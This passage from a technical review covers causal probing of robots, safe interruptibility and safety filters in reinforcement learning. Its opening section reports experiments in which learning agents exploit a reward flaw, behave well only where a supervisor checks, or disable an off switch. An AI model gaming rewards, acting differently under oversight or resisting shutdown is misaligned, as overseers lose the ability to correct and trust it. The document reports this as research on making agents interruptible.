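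Langlois and Everitt's main experiment gives an agent the choice of doing a task in simulation or in reality, and sends it to the other place 10% of the time. Completing the task properly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. When the agent is in reality, a supervisor first checks what its policy would do in simulation, and aborts the episode at a reward of −3 if the policy would exploit the flaw there. All 100 training runs of each algorithm ended with the same policy. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the task:

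| Algorithm | Preferred place | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, gets aborted | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, gets aborted | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

An honest agent would have averaged 1.8. *Discovering Agents* (2022), a later causal analysis of the same model, also concludes that ignoring the override mechanism generally lowers an agent's reward. Langlois and Everitt still think the agents with the lowest scores are arguably preferable, because their failures make the flaw in the reward obvious. Evolution strategies, by contrast, found a policy that behaves well only where the supervisor checks.

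In one of two smaller tests, an agent could disable its off switch. In the other, it could drink whisky that made most of its later actions random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled the switch and avoided the whisky.

A tester wants an arm that doesn't resist the probe but does avoid wrecking its own motors. Langlois and Everitt point out that the designer can get both by choosing what to record. If the program credits the action the agent chose before the whisky changed it, Q-learning treats the whisky's effect as part of the world and learns to avoid it. On a robot arm, the tester should therefore log the random command that replaced the agent's, but not correct the log for how a worn motor altered that command.

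### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong had already formally defined an agent that learns nothing unwanted from interruptions. Their set-up has a rule for when to interrupt, a policy to follow during interruptions, and a probability θ that an interruption the rule calls for happens. An agent is safely interruptible if, for any such rule and policy, θ can rise towards 1 while the agent's own policy still becomes as good as the best policy for a world without interruptions.

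Q-learning has this property because it values the next state by the best action there, regardless of which action is executed next. Ordinary Sarsa lacks it because it uses the next executed action. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by drawing the next action from the agent's own policy instead, a method Langlois and Everitt later called virtual Sarsa.

θ has to stay below 1 because an agent that people always interrupt at the same spot never finds out what its other actions do there. One schedule that works sets θ to 1 − c′/√n on the n-th visit to a state and has the agent explore at random with probability c/√n. With m possible actions, each then has a chance of at least cc′/(mn) of happening on that visit. The sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit, so in the long run the agent tries everything infinitely often. If c′ is 1, interruptions succeed 90% of the time at the hundredth visit and 99%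 at the ten-thousandth.

With a strict safety filter, Q-learning never gets data on the blocked actions, so it may keep proposing one whose initial estimate was too high. Occasionally letting blocked actions through would provide that data, but an emergency stop that deliberately fails one time in a hundred would be unacceptable. The theory fits random probing better than safety overrides, because uniform random commands include every action.

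The definition also concerns only the long run, so it doesn't limit what an agent might learn from a single probe. Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether policy-search algorithms, which adjust the policy directly, could easily be made safely interruptible. In a small test by Langlois and Everitt, one such algorithm, REINFORCE, behaved differently from every algorithm they had analysed. This uncertainty matters because many robotics researchers now use PPO, a newer method of the same general kind.

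The 2016 paper also leaves open the problem of scheduled interruptions, such as one at two o'clock every night. The agent should prepare for these as well as not resist them. A probing phase is usually scheduled too, and a robot arm holding a glass part should put it down before the random commands begin. An agent that ignores overrides has no reason to do this, so the tester has to program that behavior separately.

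### Mistaking an action for evidence

Some agents use a model trained on recorded sequences of observations and actions to predict what an expert would do next, and then do that, instead of learning from rewards. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega et al., 2021) shows how such a model can mistakenly treat its own actions as evidence about its situation.

In one example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The model learns from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The model lacks this information, so it gives each box a 50% chance of being the expert's choice and picks one at random. If it then treats its own pick as if the expert had made it, the probability it assigns to the prize being in that box rises to 100%.

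Random probing can cause the same mistake. Suppose an arm's usual policy moves slowly 90% of the time when a person is near and 20% of the time otherwise, and that a person is near 30% of the time. The log contains the arm's speed but not the person's position. In ordinary operation, a slow movement raises the probability that somebody is near to

0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14) = 66%

But if a random number generator chose the slow movement, the probability that a person is there is still 30%. A model that has no information about what chose the speed will predict a person who probably isn't there.

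The remedy is to treat the model's own actions, and a tester's random ones, as interventions in Pearl's sense. The model still uses what happened after an action, but drops the factor for how likely the expert was to choose that action. Ortega and colleagues compared the two approaches in three 20-round runs of a choice between five slot machines. The model settled on the best machine in only one run when it treated its actions as evidence, but mostly chose the best machine by the end of all three when it treated them as interventions. The two approaches give the same result if the model can see everything the expert acted on. Otherwise, the log needs a flag on every random command.

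### What to store when a filter steps in

Recent authors seem to disagree about whether an agent should learn from the action it proposed or the one a safety filter executed in its place. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises training the critic, the part of the program that estimates future reward, on executed actions, since it would otherwise credit outcomes to actions that never happened. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) treats the filter as part of the environment and credits outcomes to the proposed action.

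Oh and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal with the filter in place earns as much reward as the best safe policy. They assume a perfect filter that never changes and blocks an action only if it would take the agent outside the largest possible safe set. In simulated tasks, their agents had no safety violations during training and matched or beat agents trained without a filter. The result doesn't cover an agent whose filter is later removed. Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) warn in *Safety Filtering While Training* that an agent can grow dependent on its filter and perform poorly without it.

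*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski et al., 2022) compared four options on a simulated quadrotor, with five learning algorithms and ten random seeds each: storing the proposed action, the proposed action with a penalty for triggering the filter, the executed action, or a combination of the last two. Storing the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest rewards and the fewest interventions. Storing the executed action helped when the filter chose the nearest safe action but hurt when it chose a random safe one, especially with PPO. PPO assumes that its data come from the current policy, and a random replacement may be an action that policy would rarely choose. The paper therefore recommends storing executed actions only for off-policy learners.

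*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) presents SAILR, a method that uses a harsher penalty. When the filter intervenes, a backup policy takes over the real machine, but the learner's record ends with the proposed action and a reward of −1. The agent learns to avoid triggering the filter, so it can later work without one. If training finds a nearly optimal policy for this penalised task, that policy is almost as safe as the backup policy.

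With ordinary rewards between 0 and 1, the agent loses at most 2P of the highest possible total reward, plus the training error, where P is the (discounted) probability that the best policy would trigger the filter. If P is 5%, the agent could lose up to 10% of that total, plus the training error.

Such a penalty makes no sense for a random probe, which the agent did nothing to trigger. If a tester probes only when the arm is in the middle of the bench, an arm penalised for each probe will learn to avoid the middle.

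The most useful recent design for probing may be *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which trains the task policy and a separate safety critic on different data. The task policy learns through PPO from its own proposals, while the critic learns from a store of past steps. Runs controlled by a backup policy go into the store but never into the PPO updates. On a simulated driving task with three seeds, the full method scored 19.20 with no violations. When the policy trained without the filter, the score fell to 8.96. When ordinary runs replaced the backup runs, the score was 18.17, but 2.3% of runs became unsafe. Data from another policy therefore helped the critic even though PPO couldn't use them.

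### Pausing or learning during the probe

The simplest option is to stop all learning during the probe. With a default probe, the agent then loses 32,000 steps of experience, including half an experiment's worth of random actions, which are its best evidence of what it can affect.

When a probe takes over from the agent, the program should mark the agent's last ordinary step as cut short and estimate the value of the next state as if the agent had carried on. If the program records that step as the end of the task, with no further reward, the agent will undervalue what it was doing when the probe began.

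Pausing learning during the probe is harmless if the probe's timing is unrelated to the agent's behaviour. Leaving out only the steps where a filter overrode the agent's action can be harmful, because those are the dangerous steps. Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted histories is likely to bias learning, much as deleting runs with an emergency stop biases the causal test.

The alternative is to learn from the executed actions. Q-learning can use them directly, one step at a time. A method such as PPO needs a correction called importance weighting, which multiplies each outcome by the probability that the agent's policy would have chosen the action, divided by the probability with which the machine executed it. The program must therefore log the probability of execution.

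In the two-button example, suppose the agent's policy presses left 90% of the time, but a coin flip determines every press. A left press gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and a right press gets 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The weighted average reward is 0.5 × 1.8 × 1 = 0.9, which is the average reward the policy would have earned.

For a sequence of actions, the weights multiply and quickly become uneven. The average squared weight is 1.64 for one step and about 141 for ten. The 16,000 random steps of a default probe make up 1,600 ten-step sequences, but these are worth only about 11 sequences from the agent's own policy. If the coin decides 10% of steps, the same sequences keep about 88% of their value. Learning through the probe therefore wastes little data when overrides are rare, but is nearly useless to PPO when whole runs are random.

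A filter that moves each unsafe command to the nearest safe one can make the probabilities hard to work out, because it concentrates probability at the edge of the safe range and the original uniform distribution no longer applies. The cart's filter avoids this because it runs before each draw.

If the probe consists of long random runs, pausing the PPO updates and giving the executed actions to any critic that learns one step at a time seems to be the best compromise. If the agent mostly follows its normal policy and only occasionally takes random actions, it can keep learning throughout. In both cases the log should contain the proposed action, the executed action, its probability and the reason for any override. The log takes up a few megabytes per probe for a typical arm.

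## Simulation experiments on probing and on changing environments

Simulation is the natural place to check whether a probe gives the right answer, because the true answer is known and random commands can't hurt anybody.

### The Interventional Boundary Discovery benchmark

Liu and colleagues tested their method on six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated bodies that an agent learns to move. The agent receives 5 measurements from the simplest body, a pole on a cart, and 24 from the most complex, a walker. It can affect every measurement.

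Liu and colleagues then added three kinds of distractor. Some fluctuate on their own, like vibration from other machinery. Others match the size, variance and rhythm of real measurements, as crosstalk between sensors might. The rest climb during a run, as rewards often do. The easy version of a task has 6 distractors, all of the first kind, while the medium and hard versions have 50 and 100, with all three kinds included. Three tasks had all three versions and three had only the medium one, for a total of 12 settings.

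In each setting, five agents with different random seeds trained for 300,000 steps on the measurements that the mask kept. Other agents trained on all the measurements, on the true list (the "oracle"), or on lists chosen by methods that only watch. Liu and colleagues told the watching methods how many real measurements there were, but didn't tell their own method. These are some of the average scores, out of a possible 1,000:

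| Task and number of distractors | All measurements | Mask from random probing | True list | List from mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reacher_hard, 50 | 12 | 929 | 925 | 12 |
| cheetah_run, 50 | 113 | 479 | 472 | 38 |
| walker_walk, 50 | 902 | 792 | 785 | 129 |
| walker_walk, 100 | 414 | 842 | 785 | 87 |
| finger_spin, 50 | 365 | 587 | 775 | 1 |
| hopper_hop, 50 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

In reacher_hard, an arm has to reach a small target. The task has six real measurements and 50 distractors, and an agent that receives all 56 learns almost nothing. An agent that uses the mask does as well as one given the true list of real measurements.

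But agents don't always need a mask. In walker_walk with 50 distractors, the agents that received everything scored highest. The ratio of distractors to real measurements seems to matter more than the number of distractors. In another experiment with three seeds, reacher_hard agents without a mask failed with only 24 distractors, or four for each real measurement. If a machine has about two useless readings for each useful one, a risky probe may not be worth doing.

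Liu and colleagues say that their method matched the oracle in 11 of the 12 settings, including hopper_hop, where both failed. The exception is finger_spin, where the gap of 188 points may be due to chance. Scores varied by about 180 points between seeds, so with five seeds in each group the gap is only about 1.7 standard errors. The masks also contained every real measurement and, on average, fewer than one distractor. The same variability makes the matches less precise than they look, since a comparison with five seeds per group could easily miss a difference of 100 points in walker_walk.

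A mask can leave out some real measurements without hurting performance much. In the medium and hard versions of walker_walk, the masks missed about 15% of the real measurements (three or four of 24), and the agents still did as well as with the true list. Liu and colleagues suggest that the missing measurements duplicated others or had little to do with the reward.

The baseline branch doesn't need a trained agent either, so a tester can probe a new machine before anybody has trained a policy for it. Liu and colleagues replaced the branch's simple wave-like motions with the behaviour of agents that had trained for up to 160,000 steps. The masks were equally accurate in two tasks, but in walker_walk, 80,000 steps of training lowered F1 from 0.94 to 0.90, probably because a trained agent keeps to a narrow range of movements.

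### Hidden causes and weak effects

In the earlier experiment, a hidden cause that influenced both the baseline actions and 12 distractors misled mutual information but not random probing. Liu and colleagues also turned the two influences on separately, with these F1 scores:

| What the hidden cause influences | Random probing | Mutual information | Guessing past actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.934 | 0.919 | 0.870 |
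| Actions only | 0.934 | 0.724 | 0.833 |
| Distractors only | 0.949 | 0.919 | 0.872 |
| Both | 0.949 | 0.403 | 0.733 |

The last column shows a stronger observational method. It trains a neural network to guess an action from the measurements taken before and after it, and keeps the measurements that help most.

Confounding explains the last row but not why mutual information dropped to 0.724 when the hidden cause influenced only the actions. Liu and colleagues don't explain this drop. The hidden cause may change slowly and make the actions do the same, and two slowly changing signals often rise and fall together by chance. Drawing new random commands at every step avoids both this problem and confounding.

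To see how weak an effect the test can find, Liu and colleagues added measurements that the agent controls only in part:

next value = α × (agent's part) + (1 − α) × (outside part)

With α at zero, the test correctly rejected all of them. From about α = 0.05, it found all of them in both tasks, with three seeds each. The paper describes this as about 5% of the variance. But if the two parts had equal variance, the agent's share would be 0.05²/(0.05² + 0.95²), or about 0.3%, so the test may be more sensitive than the paper says.

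The test may not be this sensitive on a real sensor. The outside part in the simulation probably drifts slowly, so it adds little to the step-to-step changes that the test measures. Fast electrical noise in a reading would make an equally weak effect much harder to find.

The test's false discovery rate was 0.087, above the intended 0.05, but the stricter Benjamini–Yekutieli correction reduced it to zero. Most of the distractors the test wrongly kept were unrelated to the hidden cause. In walker_walk with both influences on, masks kept an average of 2.0 ordinary distractors and 0.2 linked to the hidden cause. Replacing Welch's t-test with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions instead of averages, lowered the false discovery rate to 0.054 without the stricter correction.

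Liu and colleagues didn't test the method on hardware, with safety limits on the random commands, or in a system that changes during the probe. Their distractors also can't react to anything, so the benchmark doesn't cover cases like a person stepping back when the arm swings. They leave indirect effects to future work.

### How much randomness is enough

In *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell (2026) replaced only a share σ of trained agents' actions and let the agents choose the rest, whereas the randomised branch replaces every action. The experiments used three simulated tasks that require coordination: opening two doors in the right order, moving to goals without colliding, and passing each other in a narrow corridor with one recess.

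An algorithm then inferred a causal graph from each set of recordings. As σ rose from 1% to 99%, the graphs came steadily closer to the true one in all three tasks, and in the collision task they did so for teams of two, three and four. The researchers also used the same recordings to train world models, programs that predict the next state. When they tested these models on agents with a very different, adversarial policy, the ones trained on more random data made far smaller errors, by a factor of about 100 in the best case.

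Across 1,240 trained models, better graphs were correlated with better predictions, but σ was a confounder. The correlation disappeared among models trained with the same σ, and a model without any graph predicted just as well when it had access to the full state. The graph helped when agents observed only part of the state or when the layout changed, and a corrupted graph was worse than none.

Varying the actions also improved prediction more than visiting many different situations. Ghosh and colleagues showed this with tic-tac-toe, where they could count every possible board. They made two kinds of data set with the same boards, one with random moves and the other with every move replaced by the one an expert would make. Models trained on the random moves predicted unfamiliar moves better in every comparison. A tester therefore can't replace a probe with a long recording of ordinary operation,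 even if the machine passes through all the same states.

More randomness isn't always better, although fully random play is the quickest way to see most of the 5,478 possible tic-tac-toe boards. It reaches 90% of them in 2,955 games, whereas play with 25% random moves falls just short of 90% even after a million games. If both players always follow the expert strategy, they repeat the same game and see only 10 boards.

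If the goal is instead to learn what happens after a single departure from expert play, making about 28% of moves at random works best and covers 90% of the cases in 112 games. A hundred fully random games cover only 32% of the cases, because random players rarely follow the expert game long enough to depart from it just once. Making exactly one random move per game, at a random time, needs 49 times fewer games than making every move at random.

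On the factory bench, sending only random commands is better for finding everything the arm could affect. If the tester only wants to know what happens when the arm deviates slightly from its normal work, occasional random commands need less data and are less likely to cause harm.

The corridor task shows another drawback of random actions. They reveal only what happens in situations that the agent reaches, and some situations take skill to reach. When 99% of their actions were random, the agents reached only 13% of the states in which they have to coordinate, because they seldom moved into the recess at the right moment by accident. Similarly, an arm moving at random may never touch a block.

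Several agents make the problem harder. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, for N steps of data and n agents, the part of the prediction error that comes from limited data is at most proportional to

1 / √(N × σⁿ)

The power n appears because trying an arbitrary combination of actions may require random draws for all n agents in the same step. If σ is 10%, this happens in one step out of 10 for one arm, one in 100 for two arms and one in 1,000 for three. A tester who only needs to know what each arm does by itself can avoid this wait by probing one arm at a time, but will miss effects that need two arms, such as lifting a heavy box.

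The formula holds the chance of reaching each state fixed, so it implies that more randomness always helps. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that this is wrong in the corridor, where more randomness sharply reduces the chance of reaching the important states.

The simulations also show that a search for delayed effects can miss them entirely if it doesn't look far enough back. In a version of the door task, the door opened three steps after an agent pressed the switch. The algorithm never found this link when it considered fewer than three past steps, and found about 60% of the mechanism when it considered three or more.

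In their ethics statement, Ghosh and colleagues write that random actions are harmless in simulation but would disturb a real system where failures are serious. They advise against uniform random actions outside simulation "without a separate safety layer", and consider reducing the number of random actions a matter of safety as well as efficiency. Like Liu and colleagues, they don't design that layer. In their tic-tac-toe experiments, a few well-timed random actions could replace many careless ones, which suggests a way to rely less on such a layer.

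### Keeping up with a graph that changes

The experiments so far kept the causal structure fixed. In *Trivium*, Chang (2026) tested a controller that keeps probing and stores the results in a permanent log. The simulated system has three variables, C, X and Y, and C may influence the other two. The arrow from X to Y is absent for the first 150 episodes, present for the next 150, and absent again for the last 200.

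In Chang's simulations, the controller had at least one arrow in the graph wrong in an average of 7.8 out of 500 episodes, with a standard deviation of 2.9 over 20 runs. About 2 of these episodes came at the start, and most of the rest after the two changes. Once the controller had recovered from a change, it made no further mistakes until the next one. Controllers that learned only from rewards had the graph wrong in all 500 episodes.

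A tester who made one perfect probe at the start and never repeated it would have been wrong for 150 episodes, so continued probing clearly helps here. But the figure of 7.8 does not include the time the probes take or any damage they cause.

The controller was supposed to detect changes with a CUSUM detector, which adds up small deviations from expected values and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold. The alarm would then make the controller re-evaluate its graph. The detector caught one of the 40 changes across the 20 runs. At the most sensitive setting tried, it caught eight and raised 46 false alarms.

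The controller still recovered, in a median of four episodes after the first change and five after the second, because it kept updating its beliefs with or without an alarm. This supports re-probing on a schedule instead of waiting for a detector. A detector that works for one kind of change can miss nearly all changes of another kind. In another experiment, where the noise grew, a differently designed detector caught all 20 changes.

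Version 2 of the paper withdraws or narrows several claims from version 1. The most important was that the controller's total error grew only logarithmically, meaning ever more slowly. Chang had measured error as the distance between each belief and the truth, but the program never let a belief go above 99% or below 1%. Even a correct belief therefore added 0.01 to the error in every episode. Over 500 episodes this adds about 5 points, more than half of the reported total of 8.8, and it grows steadily for as long as the controller runs.

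Chang had also credited the controller's success to its permanent log. On the old measure, the version with memory did better, scoring 8.8 against 67 for the version without it. But the version with memory had more wrong episodes, 7.8 against 2.5. The two versions made different numbers of probes, so neither comparison shows whether memory helps.

Long memory could plausibly slow recovery, because a controller that has collected evidence against an arrow for 150 episodes may need a lot of contrary evidence to reverse its belief. The 99% limit on beliefs may have protected Chang's controller from this, since new evidence only had to overcome odds of 99 to 1. A tester who combines repeated probes of a machine should probably give older probes less weight.

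A third correction concerns a repair procedure that Chang had thought caused the recovery. When Chang turned it off, the beliefs recovered just as quickly. The procedure did pass the corrected graph to the planner sooner, which reduced the time the planner spent with a wrong graph from 10.1 episodes to 7.8.

### A graph for each situation

Trivium's controller forgets an old graph when it learns a new one, which is wasteful if the old graph will apply again. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a door that somebody locks at night and unlocks in the morning. Pushing opens the door only when it is unlocked, so the arrow from "push" to "open" appears and disappears while the underlying rules stay the same.

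Their agent stores a separate graph for each hidden state, such as "locked" and "unlocked", and works as follows:

1. A neural network assigns the current observation to one of a limited number of hidden states.
2. For that state, the agent looks up its probability for every possible arrow.
3. It earns a curiosity reward for going where these probabilities are uncertain. An arrow with a probability of 50% adds 1 bit to the reward and one with 99% adds only 0.08 bits.
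4. It intervenes on a variable, sees which others respond, and updates the graph for that state.

The agent doesn't need the correct number of hidden states in advance. Starting with too many does little harm, since several just end up with similar graphs, but if it starts with too few, it mixes up different situations and its predictions get worse.

Zhao and colleagues tested the agent on a simulated network of objects called Chemical and on a simulated robot arm that handles magnetic objects. In one Chemical test with two corrupted inputs, the agent predicted 63% of outcomes correctly, compared with 36% for a method that learns a single fixed graph and 58% for another method that allows the graph to vary. The 5-point difference between the agent and the second method is smaller than its standard error over eight runs, so the main benefit seems to come from having several graphs rather than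 from this particular way of learning them. On the robot arm, the agent earned an average reward of 3.19, compared with 1.10 for the fixed graph and 2.85 for the next-best method.

The simplest way to apply this idea to a mask is to keep every reading that the agent can affect in at least one hidden state. The door's position would then stay visible even while the door is locked. Zhao and colleagues assume that pooling data from all states gives exactly this list of readings. With limited data, though, the test can miss an effect that appears in only a few runs.

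The word "hidden" is also slightly misleading, because the states are unlabeled but, by definition, can be determined from the current observation. A lock with a visible bolt fits this definition, but brakes that look the same whether or not they are worn do not.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge two further limits. Some states can't be reached by any sequence of interventions, and their agent ignores the downsides of intervening. The method also allows interventions that set a variable directly, such as making the door open, which takes one line of code in a simulator but usually requires a robot to push the door.

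### What a simulator makes easy and what it hides

Knowing the true graph lets researchers score a method exactly, but a good score doesn't guarantee that the learned graph will help an agent. In *CausalNav*, Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) trained agents to balance a pole on a cart and then made the pole 50% longer and heavier. The agents' graphs had an average F1 of 0.59 over ten seeds. Agents with more accurate graphs did not benefit more from the system, and the correlation between graph accuracy and benefit after the change was −0.18.

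This result is weaker than it sounds, because a safeguard let the graph strengthen the agent's preference for an action but never change which action it preferred, so the graph could not improve the scores in these tests. Zhang and colleagues also report that a reliability check rejected the graph in all ten runs of a second task. All ten rejections came from one rule, fixed beforehand, that turned the graph off in any task with more than two actions. The rule was probably a good decision, since forcing the agent to plan with the graph had lowered its score during development.

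Simulation is most useful when researchers need to run the same experiment many times with one thing changed. Chang could turn off the repair procedure and repeat all 20 runs from identical starting points. On a real machine, the equipment would be slightly more worn by the second set of runs, so a difference in results could come from the procedure or from the wear.

The experiment with the hidden cause used 60 probes of two to three minutes each, or about two to three hours of computing. At five commands a second, the same probes would take a real arm 107 hours and include 960,000 random commands of any permitted size. The commands did not wear or damage the simulated joints, so the benchmark does not test whether a real arm would survive the probing.

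The seeds in these studies also capture only part of the variation, because they change the random numbers but not the machine. Five real arms of the same model would differ in friction, cable tension and age, so agreement between five seeds is no evidence that a probe would give the same mask on all five arms.

The simulated changes are also simpler than real ones. In Chang's main experiment, an arrow appeared or vanished completely from one episode to the next, then stayed that way for at least 150 episodes. In a real machine, a worn gear weakens an effect gradually, and a loose cable may fail and recover within a single run.

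Researchers could simulate much of this. They could let distractors drift between runs, weaken the motors slightly with every violent command, and compare probes that run in two blocks with probes that mix their runs. Because they would still know the true graph, they could count the wrong masks each design produces. None of the five studies does this, although it would require only small changes to a benchmark like the one Liu and colleagues built.

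## Trials on robots and aircraft

The simulations leave out the wear, heat and loose screws that affect real machines. Most hardware trials so far have involved robots that learn while they move, not tests that produce a mask. They still show what random commands do to motors and gears, and how well some safety methods work outside a simulator.

### How random commands cause damage

Robot-learning programs commonly explore by adding a new random number to every command. Raffin, Kober and Stulp (2020), in *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, tried this on a humanoid robot's neck moved by four tendons. They had to stop early because the rapid changes in the commands were damaging the tendons, which rubbed on their bearings and would eventually have broken. This happened even though the setup kept the force in each tendon within safe limits, between 10 and 40 newtons.

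The random commands of Interventional Boundary Discovery would be even rougher. As a stand-in for wear, Raffin and colleagues use

C = 100 × average of (change in command / full range)²

which is 0 for a constant command and 100 for one that jumps from limit to limit at every step. In four simulated locomotion tasks, learning with independent noise gave values between 3.6 and 5.1. Independent uniform draws from the full range give 16.7, because the average squared difference between two such draws is one sixth of the squared range.

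At 50 commands a second, the 16,000 steps of the randomised branch take five minutes and 20 seconds. The command jumps by a third of its range in an average step, and it reverses direction at two steps out of three, or about 33 times a second. An arm can't complete such movements in a fiftieth of a second, so many of them cancel out. Raffin and colleagues give this as one reason why independent noise explores poorly on real robots. The reversals strain the gears, but the joints may barely move, so the tester has little to measure. At five commands a second, the same number of reversals takes 53 minutes. The arm completes more of each movement but is also more likely to hit something.

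Raffin and colleagues solved this by making the random addition depend on the robot's state and redrawing this dependence only every few steps. Between redraws, the robot gets the same addition whenever it is in the same state. They could then train the neck on the hardware for two hours, after which it was about as precise as with an existing controller based on a physical model.

Another solution is to change the "colour" of the noise. Independent draws are white noise, which has equal power at all frequencies, while red noise has most of its power at low frequencies. In *Fade to... Red?*, López and Cruz (2026) drove a simulated robot arm with noise alone. Their measure of jerk, which is high when commands change abruptly, fell from 2.35 with white noise to 0.12 with red. But the gripper also strayed further, reaching an average of 61 cm from its starting point instead of 25 cm. A tester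 who uses red noise to protect the gears therefore needs more free space around the arm or smaller commands.

In full training runs on four simulated tasks, red noise produced about a third as much jerk as white noise, and the robots learned at least as efficiently overall. López and Cruz calculated jerk from the commands, not from measured movement, and haven't yet confirmed the benefit on a physical robot.

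Smooth commands also make the causal test harder. The two-branch test relies on random commands being much more abrupt than the baseline's waves, and red noise reduces that difference. A slow random signal can also rise and fall with a slow distractor by chance. The tester can deal with the second problem by adapting Bojinov and Shephard's test, replacing the repeated coin flips with several thousand computer-generated red-noise sequences.

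### Hot motors, worn gears and falls

In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) describe a four-legged, 1.2-kilogram robot designed to survive random exploration, with oversized motors and joint limits that keep its legs from hitting each other. Even so, they cut the number of random steps before learning begins from 5,000 to 2,000, partly because random actions could damage the robot. The 2,000 steps take about four minutes. At the same rate, the randomised branch would take 32 minutes.

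Parts of the robot still broke during development and testing. The feet wore through, a hip cover fractured, leg housings cracked, and plastic gears wore down. A leg broke during one learning run, possibly because a screw was missing, and took ten minutes to repair. In a stress test, a heavy load held the joints still while the motors pushed against it. A knee motor in the cheaper version of the robot reached its limit of 72 °C after about half an hour and shut down.

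Some of these faults would also spoil a causal test. Dust from the wooden floor built up and changed the friction under the feet. A power connector apparently lost contact when the robot vibrated, and each brief voltage drop interrupted communication with the motors. The arrow from commands to joints disappears during the interruption. If vibration is the cause, this will happen more often in the randomised runs, where the tester most needs the arrow.

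In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) built a robot that plays video games with a real joystick. The plastic gears in its motors wore out. After the researchers switched to metal gears, the joystick wore out, although people use the same model for long periods without trouble. The researchers attributed this to the robot's jerky movements and retuned the motor controllers to make them smoother. They also added a reflex that monitors each motor's current and, if it is too high, sets the motor's target to its present position and turns off its torque for a millisecond. The robot then ran for weeks without significant wear.

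This approach suits a probe well, because the tester can keep drawing independent random commands while the motor controllers smooth the movement.

A poor backup policy can make a walking robot more likely to fall. In the simulations of *SafeExplorer* (2026), the backup policy was a recovery controller that took over whenever a four-legged robot got into difficulty. When this controller was too weak, the robot fell about three times as often as one trained with ordinary PPO. A tester should therefore check the backup policy by itself before relying on it in a probe.

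### SOOPER on a race car

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, a method that starts from a safe but slow backup policy. The designer can train this policy in a simulator or on recorded data. Several neural networks learn to predict how the machine moves, and SOOPER uses their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty.

At every step, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the agent takes its proposed action and then follows the backup policy. If the total is below a fixed budget, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action. For example, if the budget is 10 and the cost so far is 4, the agent may take an action with an estimated future cost of 5, but not one with an estimated future cost of 7.

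The agent does most of its training inside the learned model. A simulated run ends where the backup policy would take over, and the agent receives a cautious estimate of the reward that policy would have earned from there. It therefore learns to avoid triggering the backup when it can do better by itself. A bonus for visiting uncertain situations encourages it to explore.

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on a fast remote-controlled car that receives 60 commands a second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Hitting a tyre incurred a cost equal to the car's kinetic energy, and leaving the arena also incurred a cost. The average cost over five runs stayed within the budget throughout training, and by the end the car earned about twice the reward of the backup policy. A second set of five runs, with a backup policy trained on about ten minutes of real driving, also stayed within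 the budget.

The SOOPER paper reports no results for rival methods on the real car. In simulation, it compares SOOPER with SAILR, which penalizes interventions harshly, and with two standard methods that don't guarantee safety during training. SOOPER stayed within the budget in all five simulated tasks.

In another simulation, which is closer to a probe, they added uniform random noise to every action, up to a quarter of the largest permitted command, and the average cost still stayed within the budget. The safety proof doesn't seem to depend on how the agent chooses its proposed actions, so a tester could propose random actions instead, as long as the log includes the rejected ones.

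### Sampling-based safe reinforcement learning

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, check the whole policy before each run instead of checking each action. Their method draws several plausible models of the machine and accepts a policy only if its predicted cost stays within a tightened limit in every model. The policy must also be expected to collect a minimum amount of new information. If the policy with the highest reward is already informative enough, this requirement does not affect which policy is chosen.

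The safety proof requires at least one of the sampled models to be close to the real machine. If each sample has probability p of being close, the chance that none of the M samples is close is (1 − p)ᴹ. If p is one in a thousand, about 3,000 samples are needed to bring this chance down to 5%. Vignola and colleagues used 30 samples in the simulations that follow their theory most closely, and only five neural networks on the real car. They acknowledge that the proofs don't cover the neural-network version.

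The car had the same kind of task as in the SOOPER trial. The researchers collected 25,000 steps of real driving with a safe but mediocre policy, then let the car learn for 75 episodes, and repeated this with three random seeds. The cost budget was 15, which allowed light contact with the tyres, and the average cost stayed within that budget throughout. A version that checked only the networks' average prediction had higher costs during training, which supports checking every network's prediction.

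Both trials judge safety by average cost, so a policy can pass despite a bad run. If three runs cost 0, 0 and 40, their average is 13.3, which is within a budget of 15 even though one run far exceeded it. The proofs have the same limitation because they bound the expected cost. A policy with a 1% chance of a crash costing 1,000 has an expected cost of 10, which is within the same budget. A tester with a person near the machine would also need a limit on the probability of a serious collision.

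SOOPER seems the better choice for probing because it can intervene in the middle of a run. The sampling-based method cannot do this, so something else has to stop the car if its behaviour differs from what every model predicts.

### Unknown loads and broken actuators

Robots often carry loads of unknown weight, which changes how they respond to commands. *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* (2026) notes that wear, warming up and heavy loads can affect each joint differently, and that the errors may change within a single run. System identification deals with this by estimating the parameters in a machine's equations of motion from its commands and responses.

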